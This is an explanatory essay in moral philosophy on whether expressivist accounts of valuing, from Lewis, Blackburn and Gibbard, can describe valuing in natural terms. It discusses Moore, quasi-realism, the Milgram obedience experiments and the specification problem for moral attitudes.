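# Can valuing be explained in natural terms? Expressivist accounts and the objection from norms of rationality

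## Explaining what it is to value something

Valuing is the state of mind of holding something to be good, right or worth doing. A person can value honesty whether or not honesty really is good. Expressivism is a family of views in moral philosophy that explain judgements such as "honesty is good" by the attitudes people express in making them, rather than by facts about value that the judgements report. A. J. Ayer and C. L. Stevenson developed early versions in the 1930s and 1940s, and Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard developed the most influential recent ones. Expressivists commonly hope to describe valuing in natural terms, meaning words for causes, functions, dispositions and history that don't imply anything about what anyone ought to do or think. Critics doubt that this is possible, because standards of rationality seem to be part of what valuing is.

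### The placement problem

Naturalism is the view that everything, minds included, belongs to the world the sciences study. Value is hard for a naturalist to account for. Biologists can try to explain why people keep promises, and psychologists can measure how guilty people feel after breaking one, but neither seems to need the further fact that breaking promises is wrong. Philosophers call the task of fitting value into such a world the placement problem. Blackburn, in a 1998 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*, described it as "placing ethics within the disenchanted, non-ethical order which we inhabit". The boundaries of that order are vague, because current science surely contains errors and nobody can say much about a finished science. A naturalist can follow J. J. C. Smart and treat current science as the best guide available despite its errors.

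One solution is to identify value with something natural, for example by defining goodness as whatever promotes human welfare. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that every such definition fails. Anyone who grants that a man is unmarried and then wonders whether he is a bachelor has not understood the word "bachelor". But a person can grant that a policy promotes welfare and still wonder, without confusion, whether it is good. Moore concluded that "good" cannot mean the same as "promotes welfare" or any other natural description.

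Moore's argument proves less than he thought. "Water" and "H2O" also differ in meaning, since chemists had to discover that water is H2O, but they name the same substance. Goodness might be identical to some natural property in the same way. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued in the early 1990s that the parallel fails. Speakers know in advance that whatever substance guides their use of the word "water" is water. They don't know this about "good", because the wrong things could guide a whole society's use of the word, and a dissident who said so would be making a moral criticism, not a linguistic mistake. Richard Boyd, their main target, holds that speakers may not know how a word gets its reference, so goodness could still be a natural property.

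Many philosophers think that the view that value words simply name features of things leaves out how those words guide choice. R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who applies "good" to meek and gentle people and a cannibal who applies it to bold people with large collections of scalps. If each man's word simply names the features he applies it to, the two mean different things and are not disagreeing. Hare thought it obvious that they disagree, and that their disagreement is over which standard to use in commending people.

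Moore himself took goodness to be a property outside nature. On views like his there are Platonic facts about what is right or rational, which hold independently of nature and which nothing in nature explains. These would give the missionary and the cannibal something to disagree about, but J. L. Mackie called such facts "queer", and there is no settled account of how people could know them. They also cannot vary unless ordinary facts vary too. If it is wrong for Stan to lie to his teacher and not wrong for him to lie to his mother (the case comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*), the two lies must differ in some other way, perhaps in Stan's reasons for telling them. A believer in Platonic facts has to explain why moral differences always come with other differences. Hare could explain this without Platonic facts. He held that a person who commends one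 thing for its features and refuses to commend another with exactly the same features is inconsistent. This explanation is attractive, but calling someone inconsistent already means that they have failed to be rational.

Expressivists shift the question to what it is for someone to regard a thing as good, and leave which things are good to ordinary moral discussion. To explain valuing, they then need only people, the ordinary features of things, and the ways people respond to those features.

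### Expressivism's two commitments

Expressivists make one claim about minds and another about meaning. The claim about minds is that a moral judgement is a non-cognitive attitude, a state such as a desire or a plan, whose function is to guide action rather than to represent how things are. The claim about meaning is that a moral sentence gets its meaning from the attitude it expresses. Ayer and Stevenson accepted the claim about minds, but on meaning they mainly denied that moral sentences state propositions, the sort of content that can be true or false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later writers moved to the positive claim about meaning partly under pressure from Peter Geach, who pointed out that people use the words "lying is wrong" without condemning anything, for instance after an "if". A theory that covers only outright condemnation does not explain those uses.

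Expressing an attitude is different from reporting that one has it. A person can express dislike of a speech by saying "I dislike this speech", which reports her dislike, or by booing, which does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* uses this contrast to separate expressivists from subjectivists, who hold that "torture is wrong" states that the speaker (or her society) disapproves of torture. Stevenson objected to subjectivism that two people who report their own feelings about torture do not contradict each other, even when one approves and the other is appalled. He also objected that if wrongness consisted in people's attitudes, introspection or a popular vote could settle whether torture is wrong. An expressivist avoids both results by denying that the speaker is talking about her own mind.

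### Gibbard's oblique strategy

Suppose that Ruth values honesty. An anthropologist who thinks honesty is a foolish habit can still correctly write "Ruth values honesty" in her notebook. She has described Ruth, as she would by writing that Ruth is afraid of dogs, without taking a side on honesty. If she had written "honesty is good", she would have endorsed a view she rejects. So the sentence about Ruth can be a plain psychological description even if no plain description of honesty would amount to calling it good. Expressivists rely on this difference between the two sentences when they try to explain valuing in natural terms.

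In the lecture *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard (2009) takes "warranted" as his basic term. To call an act admirable is to say that admiring it is warranted, and to call a claim credible is to say that believing it is warranted. Gibbard agrees with Moore that "warranted" has no synonym in natural terms, but he thinks Moore's argument shows something about the concept and does not show that it picks out a special non-natural property. He holds that we can still explain the concept naturalistically, "but obliquely", by saying in natural terms what it is to believe an act warranted.

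Gibbard gives the example of belief in natural selection, which is warranted for people with today's evidence but would not have been warranted for David Hume with his. A philosopher who wanted a synonym for "warranted" would look for a natural property that the belief has in the first case and lacks in the second. Gibbard instead describes the person who makes the judgement. Roughly, she plans to believe in natural selection for the case of having today's evidence, and does not plan to believe it for the case of having Hume's. This description mentions evidence, a belief and a plan, and leaves open whether the plan is good.

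The natural description of such a state must include its influence on conduct. Gibbard had earlier maintained that anyone who fully believes she ought to do a thing does it, so that apparent weakness of will is really a rapid change of mind. By 2009 he required only a strong tendency to do what one thinks warranted. This is surely more believable, since people often do what they think they should not. According to *On Thinking How to Live* (2006), a review in *Mind* of his 2003 book *Thinking How to Live*, he argues for such descriptions in two stages. He first constructs an imaginary psychology of thinking and planning that meets expressivist specifications, and then argues that this psychology is ours. The description therefore fails if the invented agents do not value anything, or if they value things in a way that human beings do not. Blackburn, in *Ruling Passions*, likewise seeks a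 naturalistic ethics without reducing the ethical to the non-ethical.

### Directions of fit and functional roles

Expressivists explain what sort of state valuing is by using a distinction that they trace to G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may contain the same words, but if a list and the basket disagree, the detective changes his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, 1998). Beliefs resemble the detective's list and desires resemble the shopper's. According to Mark Schroeder, expressivists hold that believing that stealing is wrong involves a desire-like attitude, either instead of a representation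 of the world or in addition to one.

The detective example can seem to rely on an "ought", since his list is at fault if he has written "butter" and the basket holds margarine. A naturalist needs to distinguish beliefs from desires without one. Ross and Turner (2005), in *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complancency*, offer a way to do so: people tend to lose a belief when they meet evidence that its content is false, but they don't tend to lose a desire that way. Someone who wants peace goes on wanting it while the war continues. This is a claim about how people's minds work, and psychologists could test it. Philosophers disagree about whether such tendencies fully account for the difference. Ross and Turner report that Blackburn thinks causal terms are enough to describe the states that direct action, whereas John McDowell denies that anyone can characterise reality, even in scientific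 language, without relying on values and norms.

Direction of fit is a rough way to classify mental states, since it groups Ruth's regard for honesty with her wish for a cup of tea. A fuller description gives a state's functional role, which consists of its typical causes, its interactions with other states, and its typical effects. Functionalists hold that this role makes a state the kind of state it is, whatever the state is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism lists causal relations to sensory stimulation, to other mental states and to behaviour. Thirst typically comes from lack of water, and together with the belief that there is water in the kitchen, it typically sends a person there. Ruth's valuing honesty might come from her upbringing. Together with the belief that a remark would mislead a friend, it typically makes her reluctant to say it, and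 uneasy afterwards if she does. Because these effects are only typical, Ruth can tell a lie now and then without ceasing to value honesty.

### Truth, facts and the right to speak of them

People say that it is true that cruelty is wrong, that it would be wrong even if everyone enjoyed it, and that they used to be mistaken about it, which is not how they would talk if they were merely booing. Quasi-realism is Blackburn's name for the programme of showing that expressivists are entitled to talk this way, and Gibbard has accepted the label for his own work. Many quasi-realists rely on minimalism, the view that calling a claim true, or a fact, adds nothing substantial to making the claim. On this view, "it is true that cruelty is wrong" amounts to no more than "cruelty is wrong", so anyone entitled to say the second is entitled to say the first.

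An expressivist who accepts truths, facts and beliefs about value in the minimalist's thin sense can repeat nearly everything a realist says, which makes it hard to tell what they still disagree about. According to Golub's *Representation, Deflationism, and the Question of Realism*, the most promising answer is that they disagree about how to explain what moral sentences mean. Realists appeal to normative facts, or to relations of representation between moral language and the world, and expressivists do not. If that is right, the difference between them depends mostly on the account of valuing, and an expressivist whose account relied on unexplained facts about rationality would lose much of what sets her apart. Some doubt that expressivists need minimalism. Tristram McPherson argues in *Meaning, Decision, and Norms* (2022), a collection of essays on Gibbard's work, that they would lose less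 by giving it up than most people suppose.

### What an account must achieve

An expressivist account of valuing that is also naturalistic has to meet four conditions.

1. It uses natural terms only. Words such as "correct", "fitting" and "rational" may not do any work in the description of the state, unless the expressivist can explain them in natural terms too.
2. It picks out the right attitude. The description has to cover people who really do value something and leave out those who merely crave it, or fear what will happen if they go without.
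3. It leaves room for disagreement and error. The missionary and the cannibal must come out as opposed to each other, and a person must be able to think that her own past values were mistaken. She must also be able to fall short of the values she has. Gibbard notes a similar difficulty about meaning: a man who bungles his sums may still mean addition by the plus sign, so nobody can read off what he means from the answers he is disposed to give.
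4. It explains the norms that govern the attitude. A norm of rationality is a standard for how attitudes should fit together, such as the standard that a person breaks when she intends an end and refuses the means she knows to be necessary. Valuing seems to be subject to standards of this kind, and an account should say why.

Meeting one of these demands can make another harder to meet. Gibbard holds that it is contradictory to believe an act unwarranted and decide on it anyway, just as it is to believe the premises of a valid argument and disbelieve its conclusion. He adds that calling a state of mind contradictory is itself a normative claim about which combinations of attitudes one ought not to have. He also considers normative his claim that meaning "warranted" by a word consists in meeting a certain natural specification, because that claim too uses the concept of warrant.

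Critics argue that valuing consists partly in being subject to certain norms of rationality, so that a person cannot value honesty unless certain other attitudes would be irrational for her. If they are right, a description in purely natural terms leaves out part of what valuing is, and adding the norms brings in terms that are not natural. An expressivist who accepts the norms without explaining them has not explained what valuing is, and has accepted Platonic facts about rationality despite rejecting Platonic facts about value.

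## Choosing the mental state that counts as valuing

An account of valuing has to add something to desire or replace it with another state. Desire is the obvious state to try first, since it guides action and naturalists already believe in it, but people can desire things they don't value. Nora, for example, has smoked for twenty years. She wants a cigarette, wishes she did not want one, and plans to stop. Few people would say that she values cigarettes. Lewis and Blackburn added something to desire, while Gibbard proposed a different state in 1990 and another in 2003.

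### Desiring to desire

In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), David Lewis argued that to value something is to desire to desire it. He ruled out feelings because people who value things feel too many different ways about them. He ruled out belief because a person could hold the belief and be indifferent to the thing, which would make it a mystery why valuing is a favourable attitude. That left desire, but Lewis thought a person could desire something without valuing it. His example is an addict who wants a drug's daze, hates wanting it, and wishes he wanted ordinary sober consciousness instead.

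In his summary for the reprint, Lewis (1999), *Dispositional theories of value*, he defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. This reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology, so Lewis was not an expressivist. But an expressivist can accept his account of valuing without this definition, and say that "honesty is good" expresses a desire to desire honesty and does not state what anyone would desire. The account suits a naturalist well because it describes valuing as one desire directed at another, which is a familiar kind of state, and uses no normative terms.

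Lewis's account also covers people who have lost heart. In his part of the symposium, Smith cites Michael Stocker's observation that someone in despair or exhaustion may see all the good to be won and lack the will to pursue it. Smith thinks that a person who judges an option desirable either has some motive to take it or is irrational. A naturalist who is still trying to describe valuing cannot yet use the word "irrational". Lewis can describe the exhausted person without it, as someone who no longer wants the good she sees but wishes she did.

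But people want to have desires for many reasons. A junior manager whose boss plays golf may want to want to play golf without valuing golf. Lewis's formula needs to exclude such wishes, which treat a desire as a means to something else. The blog post *Explaining Higher-Order Desires* (2008) shows that this is difficult. Suppose that an addict wishes to be rid of his desire for heroin because it threatens his health. His desire for heroin is stronger than his desire for health, and his concern for health gets in the way of using heroin. By the same reasoning, he should wish even more strongly to be rid of his concern for health. He doesn't, so his wish must come from something other than the relative strength of his desires. Saying that he wishes to lose the craving because he thinks heroin bad would be circular, since the wish was supposed to explain valuing.

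Harry Frankfurt, whose work on addiction influenced Lewis, set stricter conditions for a desire to be truly a person's own. According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), Frankfurt requires that she want the desire to lead all the way to action, and that she be satisfied with wanting this, meaning that she has no aversion of a still higher order to it. Some philosophers have used these conditions to define valuing. They exclude a person who is ashamed of her ambitions for herself, but not the manager, who may be at ease with his wish to be a keen golfer.

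### Concerns a person is set to preserve

Blackburn objected that Lewis's condition is also too demanding. His example is Satan, who knows the good he has lost and the evil he follows, but has no desire at any level to change. Blackburn returns to the case in *Assessing Feelings*, his contribution to the 2022 collection of essays on Gibbard. Satan would at least regret his state, or rue the day he fell, or be irritated with himself. He might wish that he could have been different, but that wish need not be a desire to do anything now.

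In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn holds that a person's values are the concerns that she is also concerned to preserve. Suppose she likes walking by the sea and hates cruelty. She might take a pill that would make her indifferent to the sea in exchange for some small benefit. She would refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to cruelty, and the offer itself might disturb her. Blackburn also describes a gradual progression from simple likes and dislikes to more demanding attitudes. A person may dislike an act, then dislike people who do it, then feel hostile towards those who do not share her dislike. The further she moves along this scale, the more natural it is to say she has a moral view. There is no sharp line where moral views begin, and Blackburn does not need one, because each step adds only more dispositions to feel and act.

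The philosopher Valerie Tiberius has a related proposal. Lenman (2018), in *The That*, reports that she bases her account of practical reason on value commitments. These are commitments that a person stably identifies with, that survive critical reflection, and that are important enough to structure her plans and her assessment of her life. Lenman classes both Tiberius and Blackburn as Humeans, who follow David Hume in holding that values come from people's passions. The manager's wish to like golf would probably fail both tests, because he would drop it without regret if he changed jobs.

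However, people sometimes hold on to concerns for reasons unrelated to their merits, and sometimes want to lose concerns they think entirely right. Gibbard gives the example of a man whose outrage at bullying depresses him without preventing any bullying. He would be better off indifferent, and may well wish he were, but he still thinks bullying deserves outrage. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem. The harm an attitude does to someone can be a reason to get rid of it without being a reason to think it misplaced. Blackburn says he did not fully recognise the problem in 1998.

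### Accepting a system of norms

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard explained value judgements by a mental state he called accepting a system of norms, which are prescriptions for what to do, believe or feel. The book initially defines an act as wrong if and only if it is rational for the person who did it to feel guilty about it and for others to resent it, a definition Stephen Darwall quotes in the 2022 collection. On this view, someone who judges lying wrong accepts norms that prescribe guilt and resentment over lies.

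Accepting a norm takes more than knowing about it. A person may know that etiquette requires answering a letter written in the third person in the same way, and not care at all. Smith uses this example to distinguish recognising a norm from embracing it, which he describes roughly as wanting to do what the norm requires. Gibbard thought that wanting was not enough either, and he explained acceptance by describing how human beings could have come to have such a state.

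Our ancestors lived in small groups, where a person's chances depended on sharing food, exchanging help and avoiding fights. Suppose two hunters have killed a deer. Each would like the larger share, but both do better with any agreed division than with a fight. If each expects and insists on half, they go home fed, but if each insists on two-thirds, they fight. Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining gave Gibbard the idea that much of social life has this structure, in which people can coordinate in several stable ways but lose a lot if they fail to settle on one.

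Talk helps because people can discuss situations that are not in front of them. The group can go over last month's quarrel about a deer, say how the hunters should have divided it and whether the angrier man should have been angry, and move towards a common view. This affects later conduct only if people tend to be swayed by what others say, press one another to be consistent, and tend to act and feel as they have said one should. The pressure to be consistent makes it hard for a man who called for equal shares last month to demand more today. People with these tendencies would have got into fewer ruinous conflicts, so natural selection could have favoured them. Coordination would then be the biological function of the capacity, as pumping blood is the function of the heart.

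Gibbard takes accepting a norm to be the state that normative discussion tends to produce. A person who accepts a norm is disposed to avow it in free and open discussion, partly in response to demands for consistency, and tends to act and feel as it prescribes. Other norms shape conduct without any discussion. For example, people stand at a certain distance from strangers, which varies between countries, and most could not say what it is. Gibbard says they have internalised a norm, and he thinks other animals can do something similar. A person is in the grip of a norm when she has internalised it and it controls what she does even though it conflicts with the norms she accepts.

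The account is in natural terms, since it mentions only dispositions, their causes and their evolutionary history. It is also a bold conjecture about human psychology, and it could be false in a way that Lewis's account could not, because nobody doubts that people have desires about their desires.

### The Milgram experiment

Gibbard's main example of the difference between accepting a norm and being in its grip was Stanley Milgram's work on obedience. For the version published in 1963, Milgram recruited 40 men from around New Haven for what he told them was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an accomplice the "learner". The teacher saw the learner strapped into a chair, then went to another room and tested him on pairs of words. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to give a shock one step stronger than the last, using a row of 30 switches marked from 15 to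 450 volts. The shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he stopped responding. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set prods, first asking him to continue and finally telling him he had no other choice.

Of the 40 men, 26 went all the way to 450 volts, and none stopped before 300. Milgram had described the experiment to Yale psychology students, who predicted that about one person in a hundred would reach the end. Many of the men sweated, trembled and protested as they went on.

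Ordinary temptation would be an odd explanation for this, because the men did not crave anything that the shocks would bring. Gibbard explains it as a conflict between norms within the same person. One norm forbids hurting an innocent stranger. Others require people to be polite, to do what they have agreed to do and to cooperate with whoever is in charge. The obedient man accepts all of these for most occasions, but he does not accept that politeness and cooperation outweigh the stranger's pain, and he would say so if he talked the matter over with friends. With the experimenter standing behind him, he obeys the norms of politeness and cooperation anyway, and Gibbard describes him as being in their grip.

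Later experiments have reproduced the behaviour as far as ethics committees allow. Jerry Burger's replication, published in 2009, stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the learner in a later version of Milgram's experiment first demanded to be let out. In Burger's study, 28 of 40 people were prepared to go further, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's version. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 people in Poland pressed all ten switches in a shortened version.

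It is less clear what the obedient subjects were thinking. In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues published an analysis of an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 variations, subjects who fully believed they were hurting the learner gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that obedient subjects continued because they identified with the study's scientific purpose. They point out that the bluntest order, the fourth prod, was the least effective. In Burger's replication, nobody who received it continued.

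These findings matter because Gibbard's explanation applies only to subjects who thought they ought to stop. A subject who suspected the shocks were fake, or who decided that science justified the pain, did not defy his own norms. The men's distress suggests that some of them fit Gibbard's description, but the share who reached the last switch, 65 per cent, does not show how many did. Everyday experience also supports his distinction, since most people have at some time laughed politely at a joke they thought they should have objected to.

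### Whether acceptance is really a belief

Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some problems for Gibbard's norm-expressivism*, concludes that Gibbard leaves several traditional problems for expressivism unsolved, and that his solutions to others in effect give up expressivism. He allows that much of what Gibbard says about morality could survive without expressivism. Acceptance invites this kind of criticism because people treat the norms they accept as they treat beliefs. They avow both, give reasons for both, and revise both when someone points out an inconsistency. A critic could grant the whole story about the hunters and say that what evolved was a capacity for beliefs about what is rational.

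Gibbard's answer relies on the absence of normative facts from the story. A biologist who explains why people can see deer has to mention deer, because eyesight helped our ancestors by keeping their beliefs in line with where the deer were. The explanation of norms mentions hunters, quarrels and agreements, but no fact about how it is rational to divide a deer that the hunters' opinions had to match. This is a good reason to think that acceptance did not evolve to track such facts. Whether it also shows that acceptance is not a belief depends on whether a belief must have tracking as its function, and someone who understands belief more loosely will deny that it must.

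Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit raised a different difficulty in *A Problem for Expressivism* (1998), which applies to any candidate state, including Gibbard's. People use words deliberately and by convention. If the convention is to say "lying is wrong" when one accepts norms against lying, it seems that a speaker must believe she accepts such norms before she can follow it. Her sentence would then be true just when she has the attitude, and expressivism would become the subjectivism that Stevenson rejected. The best reply is that a speaker needs only a disposition to use the words when she is in the state, not a belief that she is in it. Children learn to say "ouch" before they can think about their own pains. Similarly, someone can reach a view on whether lying is wrong by thinking about lying, without examining her own psychology.

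### Contingency plans

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard replaced acceptance with a more familiar state, planning. On this view, to think that something is the thing to do in certain circumstances is to plan to do it if in those circumstances. These contingency plans cover even situations that the planner will never face. For example, a person can plan what to do if they are Julius Caesar at the Rubicon, with his army, his enemies and his evidence. This is enough like ordinary planning that the same state can explain judgements about other people's choices as well as one's own.

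Schroeter and Schroeter (2005), in *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, explain why plans suit an expressivist better than desires do. A man can have mixed feelings about courting Cunégonde, and there is arguably nothing wrong with that. It is much harder to imagine him planning both to court her and not to court her. Value judgements resemble plans in this respect, since someone who judges the same act both right and wrong has made a mistake. The Schroeters describe this as a norm of consistency on planning, which a naturalist still has to explain. They add that Gibbard thinks systems of norms could be built from plans, so his later account based on plans need not contradict his earlier one based on norms.

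Appealing to plans also lets Gibbard rely less on speculation about evolution, because anyone who studies human action needs to recognise planning. But the problem of weakness of will returns. The Schroeters point out that a person can apparently judge an act right and not plan to do it, without misunderstanding either idea. Gibbard had used the same kind of test, which goes back to Moore, against proposed natural definitions of value words. If the test is sound, his own account fails it. By 2009 he claimed only a strong tendency for the judgement and the plan to go together, which eases the problem but makes the link between them less exact.

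Feelings and beliefs raise a less obvious difficulty. On this view, judging a person admirable is planning to admire her, yet people cannot admire someone just by deciding to. Gibbard himself observes, in his 2022 replies to the essays in the collection, that wanting a belief will not make him have it. Planning to admire someone must therefore lead to admiration more directly than planning to go shopping leads to going, and the ordinary notion of a plan does not explain how.

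People can also plan for anything. The Schroeters describe Andy, whose only basic aim is to maximise hand-clasping, and who calls whatever he plans to do "zing". On Gibbard's account, "zing" means the same as "the thing to do", and both pick out the same property. The Schroeters find this incredible, because nothing in Andy's use of the word points towards, say, human flourishing. Their objection is about what the word refers to, and Andy may still value hand-clasping. An account of valuing should allow for strange values, since otherwise it would build a moral opinion into a psychological description.

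### The smoker under the four accounts

Nora's case as described leaves some things open, and the accounts depend on different ones.

| Account | Does Nora value smoking? | Does she value giving it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis: desiring to desire | No, because she wants not to want it | Only if she also wants to want a life without cigarettes |
| Blackburn: a concern she is set to preserve | No, because she would gladly lose the craving | Yes, if she would resist losing the concern that makes her want to stop |
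| Gibbard (1990): accepting norms | Not if the norms she accepts rule it out | Yes, if those norms tell her to stop |
| Gibbard (2003): a contingency plan | Not for the time from which she plans to stop | Yes, for that time |

All four accounts can imply that Nora does not value smoking, which is an improvement on equating valuing with desiring. Their verdicts differ if the details change. Suppose she wishes she did not want cigarettes, but only because they have become expensive, and she would defend smoking to anyone as one of life's pleasures. Unless Lewis's formula restricts the reasons for the wish, it still implies that she does not value smoking. Gibbard's 1990 account gives the more intuitive verdict that she may well value it, since she accepts norms in its favour and merely regrets the cost of following them.

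Suppose instead that Nora plans to stop smoking because her landlord has threatened to evict her, and she thinks the rule is ridiculous. The 2003 account does not have to count her as valuing abstinence, because she also plans to smoke if nobody threatens to evict her. Together, her plans for the two situations amount to valuing her home and regarding smoking as harmless.

A harder case for the planning account is one in which Nora has failed to quit smoking ten times and no longer plans to try. She expects to buy cigarettes tomorrow and has budgeted for them. She still thinks she should stop, feels ashamed of herself, and urges her children never to start. Lewis can say that she wishes she wanted to be free of cigarettes, and Blackburn can point to her shame. On Gibbard's 1990 account, she accepts norms against smoking that no longer govern what she does. But if thinking that she should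 stop is planning to stop, she doesn't think she should stop. Gibbard could reply that part of her still plans to stop, or that she has a tendency to stop which her habit always defeats. After ten failures that tendency may be very weak, while her opinion is as firm as ever. Accepting a norm describes her better than planning does, provided that there really is such a state as accepting a norm.

### Whether valuing needs a special capacity

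Gibbard uses the term "normative governance" for the influence of accepted norms on conduct and feeling. He and Blackburn disagree about whether it requires a distinctive capacity or only ordinary desires and feelings, plus people's awareness of how others see them. Their example is Gibbard's own reaction when young men began to wear their hair long in the 1960s. He felt disapproval, but when he asked himself whether anything was wrong with it, he answered no. According to Blackburn, Gibbard is suspicious of the special state expressed by that "no" but does not know how to do without it.

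Blackburn begins by noting that this kind of conflict is common. A woman who enjoyed a play may fear that it was boring and that she enjoyed it only because her daughter was in it. A jaded wine expert can tell that a wine may be excellent without enjoying it. Blackburn argues that people check their reactions because they pass them on to others. Someone who tells her friends that a dull play is gripping loses standing as a judge, so she has reason to ask whether her reaction depends on something peculiar to her. Adam Smith described how people internalise the imagined attitudes of an impartial spectator. If I resent a rival for winning a prize but half know that a neutral observer would see no injustice, I cannot expect anyone to share my resentment.

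This also gives Blackburn an answer to the case of the man who is depressed by his outrage at bullying. The man may wish he felt less, but he is not ashamed of his outrage. If his daughter told him that she used to be outraged too but had stopped caring because it did no good, he might be a little less proud of her. Blackburn suspects that this answer may not be enough, since pride and shame are themselves moral emotions. He proposes more broadly that the right reasons for a verdict are those that people can offer in a common search for true judgement. A mother's cheerfulness is such a reason for calling her admirable, because any unprejudiced audience would find it useful and agreeable, but the fact that a tyrant rewards people for admiring her is not.

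Gibbard replies that these explanations either miss the judgement or assume it. People are not always ashamed of feelings they think unwarranted. An impartial spectator may help someone think about whether a feeling is warranted, but the spectator's feelings are not by definition the warranted ones. People can give specious reasons as well as good ones. When Blackburn calls a reaction defective, the defect cannot be just any drawback, such as offending friends. Gibbard thinks that the relevant defect is being unwarranted, and that this is what needed explaining.

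Howard Nye, in *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices*, from the same collection, suggests part of a natural description of the missing state. Judging that a feeling is fitting tends directly to make people have it. If a tyrant rewards people for admiring a certain woman, someone who judges that admiring her would be useful may seek out flattering stories about her, but that judgement does not by itself tend to produce admiration. Nye concedes that direct influence may not distinguish the two sorts of judgement in every case, and he treats it as one of several functional roles that together identify judgements of fittingness. Psychologists could look for a state with these roles, and finding one would support Gibbard.

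Gibbard admits that specially normative states are not part of standard psychology and that the reasonable bet may be against them. Enough evidence for them, he says, should satisfy Humeans too, even if the resulting account were not strictly Humean. If the evidence is against them, he accepts that the best available approach may be Blackburn's, which explains the phenomena by a cluster of typical features, none of which is required by definition.

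Blackburn explains well why people came to question their own reactions, and his assumptions are safer, since nobody doubts that people feel pride, shame and fear of exposure. But Gibbard is right that explaining why people ask whether a feeling is warranted does not yet explain what they think when they answer. He sees a clear connection between warrant and usefulness for degrees of belief, because the warranted ones have the greatest expected value as guides to action. He does not know whether warranted feelings have any comparable advantage.

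## Testing whether the description fits valuing and nothing else

A description of valuing can use only natural terms and still pick out the wrong state of mind. Philosophers call the task of picking out the right one the "specification problem", and they usually work on one kind of valuing, the judgement that an act is morally wrong. A description of that judgement can wrongly include other states, such as dislike of a neighbour's curtains, or exclude people who plainly make moral judgements but whose feelings about wrongdoing differ from those described.

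Expressivists explain moral disagreement as a clash of attitudes, so they need to say which attitudes they mean. Björnsson and McPherson, in *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*, give the example of a sports fan who boos her own team for playing badly. She has a negative attitude to the team, but she is not disagreeing with someone who thinks the players morally blameless. Until expressivists specify the attitudes, they have not shown that the missionary and the cannibal are any more opposed than the fan and that person. Merli (2008), in *Expressivism and the Limits of Moral Disagreement*, argues that specifying the attitudes doesn't help either, because critics can then describe people who have a real moral dispute without having those attitudes.

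Some expressivists reply that what matters is whether an act is the thing to do, and that nobody needs a separate account of moral wrongness. Björnsson and McPherson think this changes the subject. The reply also concedes a lot, since Merli and David Copp have each suggested that a moral realist could accept expressivism about the thing to do.

### Keeping out dislike and aesthetic disapproval

Gibbard holds that judging an act wrong is roughly planning to feel guilt for doing it and resentment when others do it. This account is good at excluding other attitudes. Suppose a friend wants you not to move abroad but wouldn't hold it against you if you did. He does not seem to think that moving would be wrong, and Gibbard can explain this by saying that he does not plan to resent you for it. Gibbard could also distinguish aesthetic judgements by linking them to a different feeling, perhaps wonder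 in the case of beauty.

Harold (2008) collects several objections to this approach in *Can Expressivists Tell the Difference Between Beauty and Moral Goodness?* Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue that Gibbard must define guilt without mentioning moral attitudes and also rule out cases where guilt is appropriate although the person did nothing wrong. They doubt that he can do both. Shaun Nichols points out that children judge acts wrong long before they have the concept of guilt. Blackburn notes that someone could object to guilt on moral grounds, which would be very odd if moral judgements were themselves plans to feel it.

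Harold suggests distinguishing the attitudes by how they respond to a person's other attitudes. Adam condemns torture without exception. He also disapproves of any moral attitude that allows no exceptions when sticking to it would make things worse. If he comes to believe that torture sometimes has better consequences than the alternatives, he will disapprove of his own condemnation, and Harold thinks he should then drop it. Betty prefers the poet John Ogilby to Milton. After reading Hume on taste, she decides that she ought to share the judgement of literary experts, who all prefer Milton. She now disapproves of her own preference, but Harold thinks she need not give it up. This is partly, he argues, because aesthetic judgements depend on first-hand experience. A person can condemn torture at a prison she has never seen, but she should not call Wagner's operas worthless if she has never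 heard one.

The contrast is real, but moral attitudes probably do not always give way as Adam's does. Many people who found that their moral theory permitted torture would keep condemning torture and give up the theory. Harold's proposal also raises a problem for a naturalist. He considers the claim that moral attitudes do tend to give way, which a psychologist could test, but he relies on the claim that they should. An expressivist who used the second claim to say what a moral attitude is would be building a norm of rationality into the description.

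### A recipe for counterexamples

Critics of expressivism used to rely on unusual individuals, such as Thrasymachus in Plato's *Republic*, who regards justice as a swindle, or a disillusioned idealist who no longer cares about what she still calls wrong. These cases prove little, because an expressivist can say that the idealist's depression hides her motivation without removing it, or that she counts as making moral judgements because she means to talk about what the people around her are talking about. Neither reply works against Merli's argument, which is about whole societies. Björnsson and McPherson develop that argument into a procedure that anyone can apply to a proposed description.

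1. Take the attitude that the expressivist identifies with judging an act wrong.
2. Imagine a society whose word "wrong" does the same work as ours. People use it to criticise one another and to decide what to do, they apply it to much the same acts, and they argue over much the same hard cases.
3. Change the attitude, and leave everything else as it is.
4. Ask whether these people would disagree with us if they called an act wrong and we said that it was not. If they would, people can judge acts wrong without having the attitude.
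5. If the expressivist loosens the description to let the society in, look for someone who fits the looser description but is making no moral judgement.

Horgan and Timmons had used the same method against realists. They imagined a planet, Moral Twin Earth, where moral words guide conduct as ours do but different natural properties regulate their use. Most people think its inhabitants could disagree with us, so these properties do not seem to fix what the words mean. Merli's variation keeps the properties the same and changes the attitude.

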